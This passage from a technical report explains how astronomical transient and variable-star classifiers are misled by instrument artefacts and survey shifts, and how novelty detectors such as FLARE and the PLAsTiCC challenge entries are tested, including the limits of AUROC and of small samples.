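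## False signals from instruments, and classifiers moved to a new survey

Dust and gravitational lenses alter light before it reaches a telescope. Cameras and software add errors that can make a source appear where the sky is empty, or make a star that hardly varies seem to have a regular period. Instruments also differ, so a classifier trained on one survey may mislabel ordinary objects in another.

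### What subtraction leaves behind

Subtracting the template removes a star completely only if the star has the same position, sharpness and brightness in both images. Suppose the atmosphere blurs the star into a Gaussian spot of width σ, and the two images are misaligned by a small distance δ. The difference image then has a bright spot on one side of the star and a dark one on the other, each with a height of about

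0.61 × (δ / σ) × the star's peak brightness.

For a blur one arcsecond wide at half its height, σ is 0.42 arcseconds, and a misalignment of 0.02 arcseconds leaves a residue of 2.9% of the peak. If a star's brightest pixel holds 100,000 electrons, the residue is 2,900 electrons, roughly nine times the random noise. If the brightest pixel holds 1,000 electrons, the residue is 29, slightly less than the noise. The misalignment therefore causes a false detection at the bright star but not at the faint one.

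Bright stars were the main source of artefacts in Rubin's first released images, which came from a small commissioning camera. According to *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026), 35 volunteers labelled more than 11,000 detections by eye and found about nine artefacts for every real source. Noise shared between neighbouring pixels also caused false detections near the threshold, particularly in the u and g filters. Only one volunteer looked at each detection, so the labels contain an unknown number of mistakes.

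The atmosphere blurs stars more on some nights than on others, so the software has to match the sharpness of the new image and the template before subtracting one from the other. Rubin's templates typically combine only the sharpest third of the available images, because blurring a sharp template is easier than sharpening a blurred one. *Investigating the Effects of Point Source Injection Strategies on KMTNet Real/Bogus Classification* (2025), which uses images from a Korean network of southern telescopes, reports many false detections where the template was blurrier than the new image and the software had to sharpen it.

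Bright stars also have long rays in images, called diffraction spikes, caused by the struts that hold a telescope's secondary mirror. In a worked example from *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* (2025), a spike has a similar blob of light in both the new image and the template, but the difference image still contains a bright blob.

Some defects in Rubin's commissioning camera became apparent only when it was in use. "Vampire" pixels are bright spots surrounded by darker pixels, as if they drew charge from their neighbours. Some detectors also had traces of wax left over from manufacturing, which glow for minutes after exposure to light. The brightness of this glow depends on what the camera photographed earlier, so a fixed correction cannot remove it. The team masked the vampire pixels and the worst of the waxy regions.

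### Filters for false detections

Rubin's real-bogus filter is a small convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image. It takes three 51-by-51-pixel cutouts centred on the detection, one each from the new image, the template and the difference image, and outputs a reliability score from 0 to 1. The pipeline adds this score to the catalogue so that astronomers can choose their own threshold (*The LSST Science Pipelines Software*, 2026).

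The team inserted artificial points of light into images to get enough examples of real sources for training. It first trained the network on simulated images, with 89,066 real sources and as many bogus ones, and then adjusted it on 183,046 sources from the commissioning camera. The network was 98.06% accurate on test data from that camera, which also contained inserted sources. The team then checked the network on real objects, identified by eye or from known orbits.

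| Objects | Number | Share scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and other Solar System objects | 5,988 | 93.5% |
| Transients | 99 | 73.7% |
| Variable stars | 316 | 3.5% |

A threshold of 0.5 would have discarded 305 of the 316 variable stars. For technical reasons, the team could not insert variable stars into the training images. The transients they did insert usually had empty sky or a galaxy at their position in the template. A variable star already appears in the template, as does a constant star that the software has subtracted badly, so the network may have learned to treat any star present in both the template and the new image as a bad subtraction.

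Even for sources like those in the test, a network with 98% accuracy would accept many bogus sources if they greatly outnumbered real ones. The test results of 97.87% purity and 98.27% completeness are consistent with a sample split equally between real and bogus sources, in which the network accepted about 2.1% of the bogus ones. With nine bogus sources for every real one, the same acceptance rates would give a purity of 84%, so about 16% of the accepted sources would be bogus.

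Filters for earlier surveys have exceeded 99% accuracy. Rehemtulla and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could be considered solved, but add that researchers usually spend considerable time on a new training set for each survey. Artefacts vary between surveys and are hard to simulate realistically, and a filter trained for one telescope does not necessarily work on another, according to *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

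What counts as bogus also varies between surveys. The KMTNet team, following up the gravitational-wave event S230518h, treated variable stars as false detections. Its networks trained with artificial sources at random positions did moderately well on most types of artefact, but not on those caused by interpolation. Networks trained with artificial sources near galaxies often accepted variable stars as real, possibly because such sources, like variable stars, have light beneath them in the template.

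The filter runs before the novelty detector, so the detector may never receive objects that the filter discards. The filter is probably fairly unlikely to discard a new kind of explosion, because in three small images it looks like any other point of light. The risk is greater for objects that look unusual. For example, Rubin's team warns that its test results do not represent comets.

### False periods from the timing of observations

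Observing at the same time each night can make a 0.6-day period look like 1.5 days. More generally, if a star completes f cycles per day, then f + 1 and |f − 1| fit the data almost as well. Astronomers call these false solutions aliases.

Slow changes in brightness have aliases with periods very close to one day. A red giant that varies every 400 days completes 0.0025 cycles per day, so its aliases are at 1.0025 and 0.9975 cycles per day, or periods of 0.9975 and 1.0025 days. Measurements from several years can line up as one smooth cycle when folded on either period. A classifier that relies on the period may then classify the red giant as an RR Lyrae star or a short-period Cepheid. The false one-day period of the dust-forming star SV Sagittae is probably an error of this sort.

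Observing at different times of night helps expose an alias. With a one-day period, observing four hours earlier than usual shifts the phase by a sixth of a cycle, and using a second telescope eight hours away in longitude would shift it by a third.

Gaia rotates about four times a day, which creates aliases even though the satellite has no nights. *Multivariate Time-series Analysis of Variable Objects in the Gaia Mission* (2019) identifies one of the most characteristic aliases, 12 cycles per day away from the true frequency. A star with a period of 0.6 days could seem to vary every 105 or 139 minutes, like a much faster kind of pulsator. The satellite's other motions make the timing of observations less regular and the pattern of aliases more complicated.

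### False periods from Gaia's scan angle

An alias occurs only if a star varies, but Gaia can also record a period for a star of constant brightness, as Holl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Gaia Data Release 3. Gaia scan-angle-dependent signals and spurious periods*. The satellite measures each source as its image crosses the detectors, and the direction of the crossing on the sky, called the scan angle ψ, changes between visits. Software fits the image with the profile of a single point of light. A close pair of stars, a galaxy or a source with a bright neighbour does not match that profile, and the mismatch depends on ψ, so the measured brightness changes with ψ too. Because ψ follows the satellite's repeating motions, the error can look like a regular variation.

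*Gaia Data Release 3. Rotational modulation and patterns of colour variations* (2022) describes a way to recognise such sources. For each one, the Gaia team models how badly the point profile fits at different scan angles:

ln(misfit) = c₀ + c₂ cos(2ψ) + s₂ sin(2ψ)

The angle is doubled because an elongated image looks the same after half a turn. The team then calculates how closely the brightness measurements follow this curve. A correlation near 1 suggests that the scan angle is causing the variation. False periods of 18, 25 and 32 days were concentrated among sources with correlations above 0.8. Many Cepheids and spotted stars have real periods in this range, so the false periods cannot be identified by their length alone.

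ESA's *19.6 Scan-angle dependent signals and spurious periods* comes with statistics that astronomers can use to check any of the 11,754,237 sources whose brightness measurements Gaia published in DR3. The Gaia team did not remove any sources affected by these signals from the main source list. It removed most of them from several specialised catalogues, including the one for binary orbits, but Holl and colleagues warn that some remain.

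Removing these sources can also remove real variable stars. *Exploring Young Stellar Variability with Gaia DR3 light curves* (2025) rejects suspect stars because correcting their light curves would require assuming a shape for the real variation, such as a sine wave, and young stars vary too irregularly for that. After several cuts, including cuts for too few observations and for scan-angle effects, 34,793 light curves remained, or 44% of the original catalogue. Some of these still showed false timescales.

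Scan angle also affects measurements of position. *Mitigating scanning-induced systematics in Hipparcos and implications for Gaia astrometry* (2026) finds false periods near 28, 49 and 82 days in data from Hipparcos, Gaia's predecessor. For the star HIP 29616, the 49-day signal produced an apparently well-defined orbit, as if an unseen companion were pulling on the star. When the researchers allowed for scan angle in the search, 61% of the detections near 28 days, 94% of those near 49 days and 85% of those near 82 days disappeared.

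### False Cepheids beside real ones

Pietrukowicz and colleagues found that 10 of the 1,973 detections in OGLE's collection of Milky Way Cepheids were artefacts. Each was close to a much brighter Cepheid whose light exceeded what the camera's pixels could record. Another 47 detections were uncertain for other reasons.

Stray light from a bright Cepheid presumably made each false star brighten and fade along with the real one, giving it a light curve with a Cepheid's period, shape and stability. More seasons of observation would only confirm these properties. An automatic check could instead look for a much brighter variable star nearby with the same period.

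A false Cepheid that appears five magnitudes fainter than the real one beside it seems ten times farther away. Ten errors in a collection of 1,973 are only 0.5%, but three astronomers inspecting the light curves could easily miss them.

### Quasars labelled as variable stars

A classifier trained on data from one instrument may mislabel real objects observed with another. Cepheids have smoother light curves and smaller amplitudes in the near infrared than in visible light, so they are easier to confuse with other stars in the near infrared. Of 136 Cepheid candidates from the infrared VVV survey that varied periodically in OGLE's visible-light images, Pietrukowicz and colleagues accepted only 63 as classical Cepheids.

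Rubin's alerts are also new to the classifiers that sort them. Soon after the ten-year survey began in 2026, kkruszynska, a user of Rubin's community forum, reported that a beta version of the ALeRCE broker's classifier for small images had labelled some quasars and other active galactic nuclei as variable stars (*ALeRCE LSST stamp classifier tags quasars as variable stars*). The classifier also labelled many known variable stars correctly, according to the post.

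This is a user report with no error rate. The confusion is plausible because quasars and variable stars both look like points of light in a small image. Another user had often seen the reverse error in Lasair, a different broker, which labelled known variable stars as active galactic nuclei. Lasair assigns these labels by matching alerts with existing catalogues, so that error may not involve a learned classifier. The second user suspected early problems with templates, brightness calibration and catalogue matches.

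Two of Gaia's classifiers sometimes disagree about such objects. According to ESA's *12.3.4 Class overlap statistics*, about 1.12 million of Gaia's quasar candidates also have a label from the classifier for variable sources. That classifier labelled 92.2% of them active galactic nuclei, 5.3% RR Lyrae stars and 0.2% Cepheids.

The 5.3% is not an error rate for the variability classifier, because the candidate list is meant to miss few quasars and therefore includes many stars, so the label "RR Lyrae" may often be correct. The quasars that Gaia uses as reference points for measuring positions are a purer sample and give a better indication of the error rate. Of the roughly 835,000 with a variability label, only 85 are labelled RR Lyrae stars and none Cepheids. However, nearly half of the reference quasars have no variability label, and a result from Gaia's light curves is weak evidence about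 a classifier of Rubin images.

### More measurements of the same supernovae

Sasli and colleagues measured how a change in data affected FLARE, which they had trained on measurements from public ZTF alerts. In regular use, FLARE runs on Fritz, a platform that ZTF astronomers use to examine transients. Fritz supplies more measurements from the same telescope. The test objects had a median of 93 detections in 100 days on Fritz, compared with 26 in the original data. The two sets shared only 39% of their g and r observations, and 45% of the objects on Fritz also had detections in the i filter, which is almost absent from the original data.

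The team summarised the classifier's performance with the macro F₁, the average of the F₁ scores of all six classes. Every class has equal weight, so the few tidal disruption events affect the result as much as the thousands of Type Ia supernovae.

| Same 1,555 test objects | Original data | Data from Fritz |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F₁ | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| False-alarm rate, set to 1% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

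With extra measurements, the classification became only slightly worse, but the novelty alarm went off about 37 times instead of 9 for objects of known classes. The detector can mistake extra measurements for novelty because they change the features, some of which describe the timing of the observations, even though more measurements should make an object easier to identify. In an earlier version of the alarm for five-day light curves, Sasli and colleagues saw false alarms for 10% of known objects with at least nine detections and for none with three or fewer. They now calibrate the alarm separately for each group of objects with similar numbers of detections.

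FLARE's uncertainty estimates were also less reliable on the Fritz data. For each object, FLARE gives a set of possible classes that should include the right one 90% of the time, but the sets did so for only 83% of the Fritz objects. Shortening the light curves had a greater effect. A model trained on 100-day light curves but given only the first five days produced sets that contained the right class for 55% of objects, compared with 91% for a model trained on five-day light curves.

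The team tried two remedies for the false alarms. Retraining the whole system on the Fritz data brought the false-alarm rate back down but did not clearly improve the classification. The retrained system also stopped flagging ZTF26abzxgsr, the visible counterpart of a gamma-ray burst and the sort of object that the alarm should catch. The team therefore kept the original models and only recalibrated the alarm on Fritz data. The false-alarm rate on 1,882 known objects was then 0.6% for a target of 1% and 3.3% for a target of 5%. Recalibration did not change the labels, so it did not recover the lost F₁.

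A single gamma-ray burst is weak evidence that retraining makes a detector less sensitive to novelty. The burst also influenced the choice of remedy, so the chosen system's detection of it is not an independent success. The test used only one telescope, and a camera with different filters and depth could cause a larger shift.

### When a missing value reveals the class

Sasli and colleagues found another problem in their catalogue data. They had a redshift from a spectrum for every supernova and tidal disruption event, but for none of the active galactic nuclei or cataclysmic variables. This difference came from how astronomers had chosen objects for follow-up, not from the objects themselves.

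When the team gave FLARE these redshifts, its macro F₁ rose from 0.74 to 0.86, and its F₁ for active galactic nuclei rose from 0.70 to 0.95. Nearly all of the improvement came from missing redshifts. A decision tree can send objects with a missing value down a separate branch, and in this sample that branch contained only active galactic nuclei and cataclysmic variables. The improvement was much smaller when the team used only the four classes with complete redshifts.

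Ordinary testing on held-out objects cannot reveal the mistake, because those objects have the same gaps as the training set. In a new survey where most supernovae have no redshift yet, the classifier might misclassify many of them as active galactic nuclei or cataclysmic variables, possibly with high confidence.

Missing information about a host galaxy is harder to handle, because it can be a real clue. Cataclysmic variables have no host, but a supernova may seem to have none too if its host is too faint for the catalogue. The catalogue search can also find an unrelated galaxy, as it probably did for many of the 77% of cataclysmic variables with an extended source nearby.

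During training, the team therefore deleted each block of catalogue data at random for 30% of the objects, so that missing data became less strongly associated with a particular class. Without this step, adding host data lowered the macro F₁ from 0.78 to 0.73 for objects with no detected host. With it, scores improved for objects both with and without a host. Sasli and colleagues recommend reporting the two groups separately, since an overall average can hide a drop in one of them.

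### Training on two surveys together

Domain adaptation trains a classifier on labelled objects from an old survey and unlabelled objects from a new one. Rehemtulla and colleagues recommend it for real-bogus filters, especially early in a survey, when few labelled examples exist. A common form minimises the sum

L = L_class + λD

L_class is the usual loss on the labelled objects. D measures how differently the two surveys' objects are distributed in the network's internal features, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. If a new camera makes every supernova look slightly redder, the network can reduce D by learning features that the colour shift doesn't affect. The class boundaries it learned from the old survey may then work on the new one.

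D can also decrease for the wrong reason. Suppose 10% of the new survey's objects belong to a class the old survey lacked. The old survey has nothing in their part of the feature space, so the two distributions can match fully only if the network places these objects among the known classes. Training would then remove the difference that a novelty detector uses to find them.

A change in class proportions also pushes the network to misplace objects, even when none are novel. If Type Ia supernovae were 68% of the old survey, as in FLARE's training set, but only 50% of a deeper one, matching the two surveys perfectly would require the network to place another 18% of the new survey's objects among the Type Ia supernovae.

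Some methods try to align only part of the new data. DeepAstroUDA, which Aleksandra Ćiprijanović and colleagues developed for galaxy images, allows each survey to contain classes that the other lacks. Training pulls an unlabelled galaxy closer to a known class if the prediction for it has low entropy, and keeps it apart as possibly unknown if the entropy is high. This protects a novel object only if the classifier is unsure about it. Objects that get confident wrong labels, like the cataclysmic variables that FLARE missed, would have low entropy, so an entropy rule would pull them further into the wrong class.

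## How novelty detection is tested

A novelty detector gives each object a score, which should be higher for stranger objects, and flags those that score above a threshold. Testing the detector requires a set of objects already labeled as novel or as members of known classes. The detection rate is the share of novel objects that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of known-class objects that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates because the detector flags more objects of each kind.

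### What AUROC can hide

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen novel object above a randomly chosen known one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in practice. Suppose detector A ranks every novel object above exactly 90% of the known objects, while detector B ranks 80% of the novel objects above all the known ones and scatters the other 20% at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, detector A finds none of the novel objects and detector B finds about 80% of them. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates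 equally, so rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the total.

Sasli and colleagues tested FLARE's alarm on the 53 transients from families outside its six classes, using light curves of different lengths and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. With five days of data, the AUROC was 0.85 and the alarm flagged 6% of the transients. With ten days, the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.88, but the alarm flagged 23%. Part of this increase arose because the actual false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.7% to 1.1%.

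### Why most flags are false when novelty is rare

The purity of the flagged list also depends on how common novel objects are. If π is their share of all objects, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

purity = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table shows how a detector with d = 15% and f = 1% would perform on an imaginary survey and on a test set like FLARE's. A detection rate of 15% is realistic, since FLARE's alarm caught eight of the 53 transients in its main test.

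| | Survey | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| All objects | 10,000,000 | 1,628 |
| Novel objects | 100 (0.001%) | 53 (3.3%) |
| Novel objects flagged | 15 | 8 |
| Known objects flagged | about 100,000 | 16 |
| Purity of the flagged list | 0.015% | about 33% |

An astronomer would find a novel object after checking about three flags in the test set, but would need to check more than 6,000 in the survey. Sasli and colleagues point out that novel objects are much more common in their test than in a raw alert stream. Real streams also contain artefacts, which can trigger false flags but are absent from a test set of confirmed transients. Each new measurement of an object adds another chance of a false flag.

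Half the flags in the imaginary survey would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.00015%, or 15 false alarms in ten million objects. A small test cannot establish a rate that low. In the test with shortened light curves, FLARE's threshold came from the scores of 788 known objects. The strictest threshold that can be set from these scores is the highest one, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about one in 789. In the survey, that rate would still produce nearly 13,000 false alarms.

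In *Results of the Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-Series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)*, Hložek, Ponder and colleagues (2020) preferred graphs of purity against detection rate to ROC curves when classes were very unequal in size. Such a graph makes false alarms visible but applies only to the mix of objects in the test. A ROC curve does not change with the mix, so it can be used to calculate purity for another survey if the target class's share of objects there, π, is known or can be guessed.

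### The PLAsTiCC challenge

PLAsTiCC, the contest to classify simulated light curves from Rubin's ten-year survey (the LSST), ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, from 28 September to 17 December 2018. It attracted 1,094 teams, and few of the participants were astronomers.

The organisers simulated more than 100 million objects as Rubin would observe them over three years in six filters. About 3.5 million were bright enough to be detected at least twice, and these formed the test set. The training set had only 7,846 labelled objects and was biased towards bright ones, as real spectroscopic samples are. It contained 14 classes: six kinds of supernova, tidal disruption events, kilonovae (explosions from merging neutron stars), active galactic nuclei, RR Lyrae stars, eclipsing binaries, flares on small red stars, slowly pulsating Mira stars and microlensing by single stars.

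Entrants had to give each test object a probability for each of these fourteen classes and for a fifteenth, "Other", which had no training examples. Before the contest, the organisers' guide to the data, *The Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)* (Allam, Bahmanyar and colleagues, 2018), described "Other" as a class for objects that theory predicts but nobody has observed, and said it might include more than one type. After the contest, *Models and Simulations for the Photometric LSST Astronomical Time Series Classification Challenge* (Kessler, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) disclosed which types the class contained.

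| Hidden phenomenon | What it is | Objects in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium-rich transient | Explosion whose later spectra have strong calcium lines | 9,680 |
| Intermediate-luminosity optical transient | Outburst more luminous than a nova but fainter than most supernovae | 1,702 |
| Pair-instability supernova | Predicted explosion of an extremely massive star | 1,172 |
| Binary microlensing | Magnification of a background star by a pair of stars | 533 |

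Only the pair-instability supernovae fully matched the description in the guide. Astronomers had already seen a few calcium-rich and intermediate-luminosity transients, and had observed binary microlensing since the 1990s, but all four types were new to the contestants' classifiers. The organisers also simulated microlensing by cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left from the early universe, but each event lasted at most a few minutes and none produced the two detections required.

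### How the top teams handled "Other"

The hidden class, "Other", contained 13,087 objects, 0.4% of the test set, but carried 10% of the weight in the score. For each class, the score averaged −ln p over the class's members, where p was the probability the entrant had given to the correct class. It then combined the 15 averages, with double weight for "Other" and four rare or interesting classes. A lower score was better.

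This scoring rewarded entrants for choosing a good overall level for "Other", even if they could not recognise a single hidden object. Suppose an entrant gives "Other" the same probability q for every object and scales down the remaining probabilities to make room. This choice adds

−0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q)

to the score. The penalty is smallest at q = 0.1, where it is 0.33. If the entrant uses the true share of hidden objects, 0.4%, the penalty is about 0.56. The difference of more than 0.2 is far larger than the gap of 0.014 that separated first place from second.

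Entrants could not use the training set to choose this level, but they could tune it with Kaggle's public leaderboard. Kaggle scored each submission on a third of the test set, displayed the result on the leaderboard and kept the other two thirds for the final ranking. Entrants could submit up to five times a day, changing their formula for "Other" and keeping the change if the score improved.

Hložek and colleagues collected ten solutions from the top 12 teams. Seven described how they handled "Other", and all seven had tuned a formula against the leaderboard:

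- Kyle Boone, the winner and the only astronomer among the top three finishers, used a weighted average of the probabilities for Type Ia, Type II and stripped-envelope supernovae.
- The third-placed team raised supernova probabilities to a power and multiplied them by a constant, with separate formulas for objects inside and outside the Milky Way.
- Ahmet Erdem, who came fourth, worked out that the hidden objects did not resemble five of the known classes. He based the probability of "Other" on the strongest of the remaining classes.
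- Four teams, including the one in second place, used a method that another contestant had posted, which scaled the class probabilities by weights found from the leaderboard.

The top three entries all used formulas, rather than their learning algorithms, to recognise the hidden objects. These formulas depended on feedback about which known classes the objects resembled, which a survey doesn't have until someone confirms the first examples of a new phenomenon.

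Without the hidden class, the first- and second-placed entries in the contest would have swapped places. All ten solutions scored better on the public third of the test set than on the rest, as expected if the teams had partly fitted their methods to that third. The third-placed team had been ahead of the second-placed team on the public leaderboard.

### What the hidden objects resembled

The top three entries generally gave the hidden objects a higher probability of being "Other" than of belonging to any known class, but they often gave substantial probabilities to Type II and stripped-envelope supernovae too. Hložek and colleagues explain that three of the four hidden phenomena have supernova-like light curves. The formulas also add to the confusion because they calculate the probability of "Other" from the supernova probabilities, so the two rise together.

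For the same reason, ordinary supernovae looked novel. Boone's entry often gave real stripped-envelope supernovae a probability of about 0.4 for "Other". Such false alarms had a limited effect on the score, which averaged over each class separately, but they would overwhelm a search for new phenomena. The test set contained about a million Type II supernovae, so a detector that flagged only 5% of them would produce about 50,000 false alarms, nearly four times the number of hidden objects.

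Hložek and colleagues did not analyse the four phenomena separately. Since 74% of the hidden objects were calcium-rich transients, the results provide little information about the other three.

A classifier can also recognise simulated objects by flaws in the simulation. Some of the model spectra did not extend far enough into the ultraviolet, so very distant objects would have had no light in the u filter, and a classifier could have learned to use this false clue. The organisers extended the spectra and checked for similar flaws, partly by training a simple classifier to see whether the task was too easy. They did not run that check on the hidden class, so an unnoticed flaw in one of its four models could have made the class easier to detect.

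### Deleting a known class

Researchers usually test a detector by removing one class from the training data, retraining the classifier and checking whether the detector flags objects from the missing class. They can repeat this for every class, using real objects with known labels.

Sasli and colleagues examined whether success in this test predicts success on objects that were never in the taxonomy. From 14 novelty scores, they chose one for its performance on five deleted classes and applied it to the sixth. This raised the mean AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81, but choosing a score in the same way for the untrained families lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.55, little better than guessing. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because there were so few untrained objects, but the selection clearly did not bring the improvement seen on the deleted classes.

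Their explanation is that the deleted classes are coherent and well sampled, while the unknown families are small. The 304 cataclysmic variables, for example, share features, so when the class is missing from training, a suitable score can pick out the region they occupy. A few unrelated objects may not share a region. The best score also varied with the target. Scores that measure how dense the training data are around an object found the deleted cataclysmic variables but were little help in finding the untrained families.

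The way astronomers choose a classifier's classes probably also makes the test easier. A light-curve classifier usually includes a class because its light curve or surroundings distinguish it. FLARE has no separate class for stripped-envelope supernovae because they don't stand out enough in these ways. Astronomers define most of the untrained families by their spectra instead. Calcium-rich transients are recognisable from late spectra, and outbursts of luminous blue variables can resemble a subtype of Type II supernova. A detector's result on a deleted class that light curves identify well is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on a family that they may not identify at all.

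A deleted class may also be easier to detect than an unknown phenomenon, because researchers may have already chosen features to identify that class. For example, the distance between a flare and the centre of its galaxy helps to identify tidal disruption events. If researchers include that feature for this purpose and then delete the class, the detector still has the measurement most likely to reveal these events.

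### What one to six objects can show

Families absent from the training data provide a more direct test, but FLARE's test had few objects from most of them. Apart from the classical novae, each family had only one to six members, and together they had 16. If a detector's true detection rate for a family is d, the probability that it misses all n members in the test is (1 − d)ⁿ. The table gives the highest detection rate at which the detector would still miss every member at least 5% of the time.

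| Objects in the sample | Highest detection rate compatible with finding none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 37 | 8% |

A detector that finds three quarters of calcium-rich transients could still miss both of FLARE's, so missing them is weak evidence that a detector performs poorly. Finding the only member of a family is equally weak evidence that it performs well, since a detector that finds one in 20 such objects would do so 5% of the time.

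AUROC values for small families are just as uncertain. If a detector ranks objects at random, its AUROC for n novel objects typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.29/√n, which is 0.12 for six objects and 0.20 for two. The four families with more than one member had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75, a range too narrow to show which family is easier to detect. The AUROC for all 16 objects together was 0.73. With 16 objects, random ranking typically differs from 0.5 by only 0.07, so the detector did better than chance overall, although it caught only one of the 16 at the 1% setting.

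Combining small families with a large one can hide the small families' results. In FLARE's test, the 37 classical novae had an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging over all 53 objects gives 0.86, which mostly reflects the novae. Sasli and colleagues therefore report the novae and the other 16 objects separately.

Some labels are also ambiguous. The catalogue behind FLARE lists calcium-rich transients under two names. The two objects under one name counted as novel in the main test, while three under the other counted as core-collapse supernovae. A detector that treated all five alike would get either two or three of them wrong.

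### Measuring how surprising an observation is

A newer measure compares observations directly, without a classifier. *An Information-Theoretic Metric for Transient Classification and Novelty Detection* (Ouyang, Malz and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of three Rubin measurements from a single night. Two measurements through different filters, about 30 minutes apart, give a colour. In about 4% of cases, a third follows about four hours later through one of the same filters, which gives the change in brightness.

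The researchers divide the possible measurement sets into cells by filter, time between measurements, colour and change in brightness. They use simulated objects of a known class to estimate q(x), the probability that a measurement set from that class falls in cell x. A new measurement set in cell x has a surprisal of −ln q(x), which is 0.7 if the cell contains half the class's measurement sets and 6.9 if it contains a thousandth of them.

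For a whole population, the average surprisal is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Here p describes the population under examination and q the known class, and swapping them changes the result. Suppose supernovae are spread evenly over 100 cells and active galactic nuclei all fall in one of those cells. With supernovae as the known class, the nuclei have an average surprisal of only 4.6. In the reverse comparison, 99% of the supernova measurements fall in cells where q is zero, so their surprisal, −ln q, is infinite. Ouyang and colleagues avoid this by assigning empty cells a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which gives each of these measurements a surprisal of about 37. The average is then about 36, but it depends almost entirely on the choice of 10⁻¹⁶. A cell may also be empty only because the simulation contained too few objects.

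The researchers tried the measure on Type II supernovae, stripped-envelope supernovae, active galactic nuclei and kilonovae from the PLAsTiCC simulations. The two kinds of supernova resembled each other, and kilonovae were the most distinct. Each class was least surprising when compared with itself, but the mathematics of cross-entropy guarantees this. Active galactic nuclei were less surprising than their different physics might suggest, because their measurements fall within the range that supernovae cover. A new phenomenon inside that range could also go unnoticed.

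This test checks known classes, and Ouyang and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate for novel objects. The measure also does not account for how often each kind of event occurs. If only one Type II supernova in 10,000 would produce a given set of measurements, that set is surprising, but a million Type II supernovae would produce it about 100 times.

The measure may be more useful for choosing when and through which filters to observe. The researchers propose comparing observing plans by how different the known classes look under each one. If two kinds of object produce the same distribution of measurements under a plan, no detector that relies on those measurements can separate them, however well it is trained.

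## Detecting novelty from the classifier's own output

The fastest novelty detectors reuse the numbers that a classifier already computes to choose a label. They need no examples of novelty, and most add almost no computing time. They can work only if an unfamiliar object changes those numbers.

### Scores from a single prediction

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the chosen label. A detector flags an object if this probability is below a threshold. Entropy also takes the other classes into account:

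H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

An object with class probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same maximum probability as one with 50%, 25% and 25%, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Entropy therefore ranks the second object as more unusual, while the maximum probability ranks them equally.

Neither score can separate stars A and B from the earlier example, whose logits were 9, 4, 3 and 1, −4, −5, because both stars have the same probabilities. The energy score avoids this problem by using the logits directly:

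E = −ln Σ exp(z_k)

The logarithm of the sum, called the log-sum-exp, is 9.01 for star A and 1.01 for star B. Their energies are −9.01 and −1.01. A detector flags objects with high energy, such as star B.

Energy can also distinguish an object that fits two classes from one that fits none. Logits of 9, 9 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, 1 and −5, about 50% for each of the top two classes, but their energies are −9.69 and −1.69. Sasli and colleagues point out that any score computed after softmax loses this difference.

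Ordinary training does not guarantee that unfamiliar objects have higher energy, because the loss does not constrain the overall level of the logits. In FLARE's test on the 53 transients from families absent from training, the energy score's AUROC rose from 0.63 with five days of data to 0.79 with 100 days. But at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the score never flagged more than 6% of these transients.

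ODIN, short for Out-of-distribution Detector for Neural Networks, modifies the maximum probability in two ways. It first divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Ordinary softmax gives the top class a probability above 99% for both star A and a star with logits 20, 4 and 3. With T = 10, the probability falls to 46% for star A and 72% for the other star, which makes them easy to tell apart. But changing the temperature cannot separate stars A and B.

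ODIN then changes the input x slightly, in the direction that raises the top probability:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ ln p_max)

Here ∇ ln p_max is the slope of the log-probability with respect to each input number, and ε is the size of the step. The step usually raises p_max more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, so it can separate objects that had equal probabilities. It has no effect on a decision tree, whose output is constant within each box. Someone also has to choose T and ε, and if they tune them on novel objects, the detection is no longer blind.

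### Disagreement between repeated predictions

Another approach is to measure how much repeated predictions for the same object differ. They can come from one network with MC dropout, as in SuperNNova, or from an ensemble of networks trained from different starting weights. With N predictions of a class's probability, the mean and variance are

p̄ = (1/N) Σ p_i and Var = (1/N) Σ (p_i − p̄)².

If every prediction gives "Cepheid" a probability of 50%, the variance is zero. The star is ambiguous under every prediction, perhaps because it lies between two well-sampled classes. If half the predictions give 99% and the other half 1%, the mean is still 50%, but the variance is 0.24, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such a star.

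Fifty predictions take about 50 times as long as one, and an ensemble also needs several rounds of training. The predictions may still agree on a wrong label, as many did for SuperNNova's fake light curves.

### Deep-LC and the heartbeat stars

*Identifying Light-curve Signals with a Deep-learning-based Object Detection Algorithm. II* (Cui, Armstrong and Feng, 2023) presented an early comparison of these scores on light curves. It used Deep-LC, a classifier designed to work with data from different surveys. One of Deep-LC's networks examines an image of the light curve and selects sections to enlarge. Another examines the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the star varies at each frequency, and folds the light curve on the most prominent periods. The combined system correctly classified 94% of variable stars with seven classes, and 87% of objects with 17 classes that included supernovae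 and active galactic nuclei.

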